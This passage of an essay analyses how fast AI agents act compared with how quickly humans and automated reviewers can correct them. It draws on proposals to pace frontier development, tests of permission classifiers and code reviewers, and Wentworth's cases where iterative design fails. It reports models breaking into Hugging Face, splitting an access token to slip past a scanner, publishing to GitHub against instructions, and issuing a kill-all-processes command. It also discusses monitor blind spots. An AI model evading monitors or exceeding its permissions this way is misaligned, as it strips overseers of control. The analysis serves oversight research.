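One reply to the objection is that bottlenecks differ between domains. An agent can delete files, transfer money or sell shares without anyone's cooperation, while a new application needs customers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so they did harm before any product had spread through the economy. This is a problem for the claim that risks arise at deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that giving an agent a route to other people's computers is a kind of deployment, but then deployment can begin long before any customer sees the product.

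A fast domain isn't always more dangerous than a slow one, however, because immediate effects are sometimes easy to undo. After the crash of May 2010, the exchanges canceled the most extreme trades, while a badly placed dam takes years to build and even longer to put right. But Knight could not undo its losses, and nobody can be sure of erasing every copy of a stolen file.

Slow changes in the world can make matters worse by hiding a mistake while the system repeats it. Suppose a city lets an AI system approve building permits, and it approves ten houses a day. Its objective counts new homes but omits drainage. Each house takes two years to build, and the flooding starts only after people move in. If builders can start work on every permit, 7,300 houses are finished or under construction when the first complaint arrives.

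Now suppose the city has enough builders to start only 500 houses a year. After two years they have started 1,000, and the city can withdraw the other 6,300 permits. The shortage of builders lowers ε because it limits how much happens per unit of time, so the objection works for limits of this kind. But a delay between action and visible harm, such as the long construction time, adds to feedback latency (τ) and so increases the effective step size.

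Even a real limit helps only if someone uses the time it provides. OpenAI made poor use of the two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But buyers returned to the E-Mini market after a five-second pause because many traders were already watching and could act immediately.

### Continuous but fast

Governments also need time to respond, and they may not get it even if progress has no sudden jumps. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified possible takeoffs, or transitions from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, by how long they would last. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries and leave time for new laws and institutions. A moderate one would last months or years, enough for some response but not for much testing or negotiation. A fast one would last minutes, hours or days.

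All three could be perfectly smooth. Matthew Barnett wrote in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, a 2019 forum post, that continuous does not necessarily mean slow. A continuous quantity passes through every intermediate value, but it may do so too quickly for people to act.

Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is describing a problem that his own company helps to create. The effective step size gives the comparison a number. For a quantity that doubles every T months, the growth before a correction can take effect is at most

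2^((δ + τ)/T)

Suppose a law takes 24 months from the first observation of a problem until it comes into force. If the quantity doubles every four months, it rises 64-fold before the law takes effect. If it doubles every seven months, it rises about 11-fold. If legislators look at the subject only once a year, δ adds up to 12 months, and the quantity can rise by as much as 512-fold at the faster rate or about 35-fold at the slower one. If an agency already has the power to act and does so within a month of noticing a problem, the quantity rises by at most about 19% in that month, even at the faster rate.

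These doubling times resemble those of METR's task horizons, the length of tasks that models complete half the time. METR found a doubling time of about seven months over 2019–2025, and several later estimates are near four months. But task horizons measure capability, and the figures on software releases suggest that a model with a horizon 64 times longer does not change the world 64 times as much. The calculation shows how far out of date a law's assumptions about AI systems may be, but not how much harm occurs in the meantime. A law that sets a general duty, such as independent testing of new models, may also remain suitable for much longer than one written for particular abilities.

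In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask what would happen if a century of technological progress happened within a decade while people still made decisions at their present pace. A two-year law would then span what used to be 20 years of change. The events of the Cuban missile crisis, which took 13 days in 1962, would take about 31 hours.

The scenario combines fast change with slow decisions, but slow decisions would hold back much of the century's change if new drugs, power stations and weapons still need approval, funding and construction. The scenario is more plausible where inventors can act without waiting for anyone, or where governments fear a rival enough to skip the usual steps. In those cases, institutions would also have the least time to correct a mistake.

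### Slowing development

If institutions can't speed up, developers could slow capability growth instead. If capability doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would rise 8-fold instead of 64-fold over a 24-month delay. Halving the rate of exponential growth reduces the growth factor to its square root, so even a moderate slowdown makes a large difference over a long delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed such a slowdown in September, citing AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face attack. Under his plan, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants companies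 to set standards voluntarily in the meantime because laws take time to pass.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world and developers would have learned little from them about controlling more capable ones. He says today's models offer a great deal to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but only if developers used it to improve alignment.

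*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that the limit could require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic's own experimental version of this wait is 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

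We can estimate the most that such waits could achieve by assuming that capability doubles with each new model, every 120 days, and that all progress stops during the wait.

| Wait before using each new model | Time to double | Rise over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 64-fold |
| 14 days | 134 days | 41-fold |
| 60 days | 180 days | 16-fold |
| 90 days | 210 days | 11-fold |

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited. But a wait also creates a feedback opportunity before each new model starts to shape the next, if someone examines the model and has the power to stop it. Amodei's legislative proposals would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests.

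Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a single delay postpones growth without slowing it afterward. If capability then doubles every four months as before, a 24-month law still spans a 64-fold rise.

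Some critics find this too weak. The blogger thezvi supports the call for risk reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks companies could easily game them and says evaluators have not received the full access that companies promised. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

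In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, agrees that people must keep practical control over how AI develops. But he fears that rules against recursive self-improvement will treat ordinary uses of AI in research as dangerous and hold back fields such as medicine. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, the most extreme scenarios are unlikely soon, but institutions could still fall behind because the 64-fold rise requires only steady doubling.

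Governments have been less enthusiastic than the companies. President Trump rejected the September proposal, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The companies' record is mixed. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but both it and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models after September, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

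Progress inside Anthropic may even have sped up. Ball describes a METR study which found that, as of October 2026, the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic removed so much data from the public version that outsiders can't check the result properly. October was also too early to judge a proposal made in September.

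Slower development would lower ε only indirectly, because a company could stop improving its models and still run ten times as many copies or give them access to more bank accounts. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but suggests that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would limit changes that depend on customers, but it would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test.

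## Whether faster review removes the problem

In 2010, an automatic safeguard paused E-Mini trading before anyone understood the crash. Such checks suggest another objection, which is that if a machine can review actions as quickly as another machine takes them, the review interval shrinks as the agent speeds up. An agent that takes one action a second and is checked every minute takes 60 actions between checks. An agent a hundred times faster also takes 60 if it is checked every 0.6 seconds, so its extra speed doesn't increase the effective step size.

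### Automatic approval in practice

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it acts. In auto mode, a classifier model allows or blocks each action in the user's place. Anthropic designed the classifier to stop overeager behavior, such as an agent deleting remote code branches because it misread an instruction.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts, and auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested. Hyrax reports that in one test with 1,053 dangerous commands, people caught 143 (13.6%) and the classifier caught 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The company was testing its own product, but the gap is very large. Users also reject 39% of the agent's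 plans, so they seem to pay more attention when judging a whole plan.

Other tests of the classifier were less favorable. gu-log (2026) summarizes an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate stress test in which the classifier missed 81% of actions that went beyond the agent's authority (115 of 142). A miss rate therefore depends on the mix of actions as well as on the reviewer. Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic does not consider auto mode a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

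### How well AI reviewers find faults in code

Tests of code review also give very different results. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models on 90 proposed changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of small chip designs, with one faulty and one correct design in each pair. The models saw one design at a time, along with its specification. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 changes that had each introduced a known fault into a real project.

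| Study | Faults missed | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 45–78%, depending on model and effort | 6–20% |
| Mahmud | At most 3.5% for 11 models, 26% for the other | 2–59% |
| Pereira and colleagues | About 67% for the best systems, 92% for a commercial one | No comparable figure |

The reviewers did best when they had a written specification and a small, self-contained design. Shen and colleagues' reviewers had a harder job because the usual tests had already removed the easier faults. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not require what the stricter test checks, so some apparent misses may have been correct decisions. Results on artificial examples can also overstate how well reviewers do on real code. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) scored reviewers from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to those that found most faults and raised few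 false alarms. The score was 0.847 on artificial code and 0.066 on real pull requests.

AI review can still be useful. In Shen and colleagues' study, the strongest model at high effort typically took under a minute and cost about 12 cents per review. If a sixth of incoming changes are wrong, using it would raise the share of accepted changes that are correct from 83% to 91%. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that AI could replace at least one round of manual review of automated bug reports at a company, though some manual review was still necessary. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI should assist human reviewers, not decide alone which changes to merge.

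### Watching a whole course of action

A fast check can also cover too little. OpenAI describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after it detected an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two pieces and joined them later. The scanner never checked the whole token at once, so a faster scanner would have missed it too.

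OpenAI's new monitor checks the whole sequence of actions so far. If the sequence seems to be crossing a boundary, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The pause keeps the user's thinking time from adding to the effective step size, but each false alarm delays the work until the user responds.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. One of these was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. It timed out before it ran, so the low rating may be partly due to luck. OpenAI gives no error rates, and the test covered only kinds of failure that people had already noticed.

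### A fast loop inside a slow one

An automated reviewer follows its own proxy, either a list of rules or a pattern learned from examples, and people have to notice when this proxy is wrong and correct it. Review then has a fast loop, in which the automated reviewer checks the agent, and a slow loop, in which people check the reviewer. Wiener's two time scales remain, but the gap is now between the reviewer and the people who oversee it.

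Suppose an agent can change the world by at most 1 unit a second. An automated reviewer checks the agent every second and needs another second to correct it, so the effective step size is at most 2 units for harm the reviewer recognizes. People check the reviewer once a week and need another week to improve it. For harm the reviewer doesn't recognize, the step size can therefore be as large as 1.2 million units, the most the agent can change in two weeks. Making the reviewer ten times faster would reduce the 2 units to 0.2 but leave the 1.2 million unchanged.

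The larger figure is a worst case, in which the agent spends all its time on harm the reviewer can't see. A good reviewer misses much less harm. But a fixed miss rate, such as 1% of harmful actions, doesn't keep the harm small if the agent speeds up.

| | 10 harmful actions a day | 10,000 harmful actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Missed per day | 0.1 | 100 |
| Missed in the 14 days before people can correct the reviewer | 1.4 | 1,400 |
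| Missed per year | About 37 | 36,500 |
| Miss rate that would allow one miss every ten days | 1% | 0.001% |

The people in the slow loop have to find the harmful actions the reviewer missed among everything it approved. If the faster agent takes a million actions a day, the reviewer approves about 990,000, of which 100 are harmful. Someone who reads 50 approved actions a day at random will find a harmful one about every 200 days, and in that time about 20,000 harmful actions will have gone through.

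The people running the review could learn its miss rate sooner by planting harmful actions and counting how many the reviewer approves. But they can plant only the kinds of harm they think of, and planted actions may be easier to catch than real ones. On the same 42 chip designs, Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 artificial ones.

People also have to decide how many missed overeager actions they will accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. In the evaluation gu-log summarizes, the first stage of Anthropic's classifier missed 6.6% of the real overeager actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the rest of the system cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At a million ordinary actions a day, that is 4,000 false alarms instead of 85,000.

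### When the reviewer always misses the same thing

The 100 daily misses could arise in two ways. Every harmful action might have a 1% chance of getting through, or the reviewer might catch 99% of harmful actions every time but never recognize the remaining 1%, such as transfers to a particular kind of account. The second pattern is much worse, even though the totals are the same.

A second reviewer of the same quality would reduce the 100 daily misses to about one if misses were random, but would still miss all 100 if it had the same blind spot as the first. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that review code written by models of the same family. If an agent keeps trying the same harmful action, a reviewer with random misses will almost certainly stop it by the second attempt, but a reviewer with a blind spot for that action will let it through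 every time.

Many of AI reviewers' mistakes appear to be systematic. Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts on each design, and all five agreed in 93–94% of cases. Taking a majority vote never improved accuracy. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews, no verdict changed, although such a small sample can't rule out changes in up to 16% of cases. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to find objections, unanimously agreed that a nonexistent security flaw was real. A single practical test showed that they were wrong. So a different kind of check may help more than another opinion.

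Training can make a blind spot harder to notice. Suppose developers train the agent to avoid blocked actions, and the number of harmful actions the reviewer catches falls from 9,900 a day to 100. Training gives the agent no reason to avoid the other 100 a day that the reviewer always misses, so the harm that reaches the world stays the same even though the reviewer's records show a 99% improvement. One advantage of systematic mistakes is that people may be able to remove all of them with one correction once they find the cause.

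### Where frequent feedback fails

Even a tireless reviewer with no blind spots of this kind could fail. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that people will probably survive advanced AI if they can keep trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He therefore looks for cases where this process fails, and in some of them reviewing every second would not be enough.

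One example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly but did damage to people that took decades to become clear. Lead was already known to be poisonous, so there was some reason for caution, but testing engines more often would not have revealed the damage sooner. Selling the fuel in one city first would have limited the harm, but Wentworth thinks a test would have had to be large and run for decades.

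Harm can also stay hidden because nobody measures it. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator. It works perfectly, so he shares the plans without thinking to ask whether people could easily turn it into a bomb. Testing its power output more often would not reveal that danger. An AI reviewer might raise the missing question, but people would still need to judge its answer. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord whose advisers disagree about a strange powder. One says it will explode, the other says it lets people see distant places, and the lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right.

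In both cases, as with the slowly leaking tire, the effective step size stays large no matter how often people check. Other failures can happen even when the effective step size is small.

A single small action may have effects that later review can't undo. OpenAI told one of its models to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the model also published them on GitHub. OpenAI closed the public post quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. Only a check before the model posted to GitHub could have kept the method private.

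Standards can also drift when a reviewer compares each version of a service only with the previous one. Suppose she rejects any loss of quality above 3%. If each change loses 2%, she approves every one, and after 50 changes only 36% of the original quality is left. If she had reviewed the service only after every second change, she would have seen a loss of about 4% and rejected it. More frequent review makes this problem worse unless she also compares the service with a much older version. Wentworth quotes Christiano's warning that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

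Finally, a system may change what the reviewer sees or believes. Wentworth describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard shows fewer errors but customers are no better off. In Christiano's example, trial and error is a good way to learn what persuades a voter called Bob to vote for Alice, but a poor way to help him work out whether he should. Faster feedback would mainly speed up the persuasion.

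Organizations often hide their problems, and Wentworth argues that humanity has survived this because they have so far lacked the power to do fatal damage. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) objects that correcting an AI step by step is risky but not certain to fail. The essay considers an AI of roughly human ability that usually accepts correction, with large teams watching its behavior and studying its internal workings. It estimates the chance of success at about 11% by multiplying rough guesses of the chance of avoiding disaster from each of three causes: a sudden jump in ability (75%), deception (50%) and confusion about the goal (30%).

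In the discussion, Wentworth answers that people who measure an easy substitute for something hard to observe usually misunderstand how the two are related. He makes an exception for markets where enough customers can recognize a problem. The essay's reasons for hope depend on better evidence, such as having skeptical experts read reworded versions of the AI's arguments, rather than more frequent checks. Its case against certainty seems sound, since imperfect tests can still reveal some mistakes, but an 11% chance of success is a poor reason to rely on them.

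### Where rare feedback is enough

Some systems need very little supervision. A writer can let a program rewrite her novel a thousand times overnight if she keeps the original. She may lose a night's work, but as long as the program hasn't emailed the new chapters to her publisher, she can undo everything else.

A sound objective can also make frequent review unnecessary. Suppose a program searches for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is a given very large number. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying, and searching harder doesn't make a correct answer worse. The program could run for a month without review and waste only computing time. This is safe because the objective covers everything that matters about the answer and the search affects little else.

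The same is true of a system that acts only inside a test environment. A chess program can play itself a million times before anyone checks its games. Review becomes important when someone uses the results outside the test or when the system can get out, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. OpenAI's model needed about an hour to find the weakness that let it publish on GitHub, so a daily check would have come too late.

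### Whether a small effective step is necessary or sufficient

Safety doesn't require a small effective step, because the chess program can move very far between reviews without harming anyone. A small effective step also doesn't guarantee safety, because one small action can be irreversible and a reviewer can approve a long decline one step at a time.

Faster review removes the problem if the reviewer recognizes harm by a standard that doesn't drift, has the power to intervene, and can repair any damage done within one step. An automated reviewer can meet these conditions for some kinds of harm but not others, so its speed helps only with the harm it recognizes.

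A small effective step matters most when the system can affect an attribute its objective omits and people can't fully undo the damage. A system with a large effective step may still do good then, as the slower recommender sometimes did in the worked example. But people can't count on this unless something else, such as a reliable limit on what the system can affect, protects what the objective omits.
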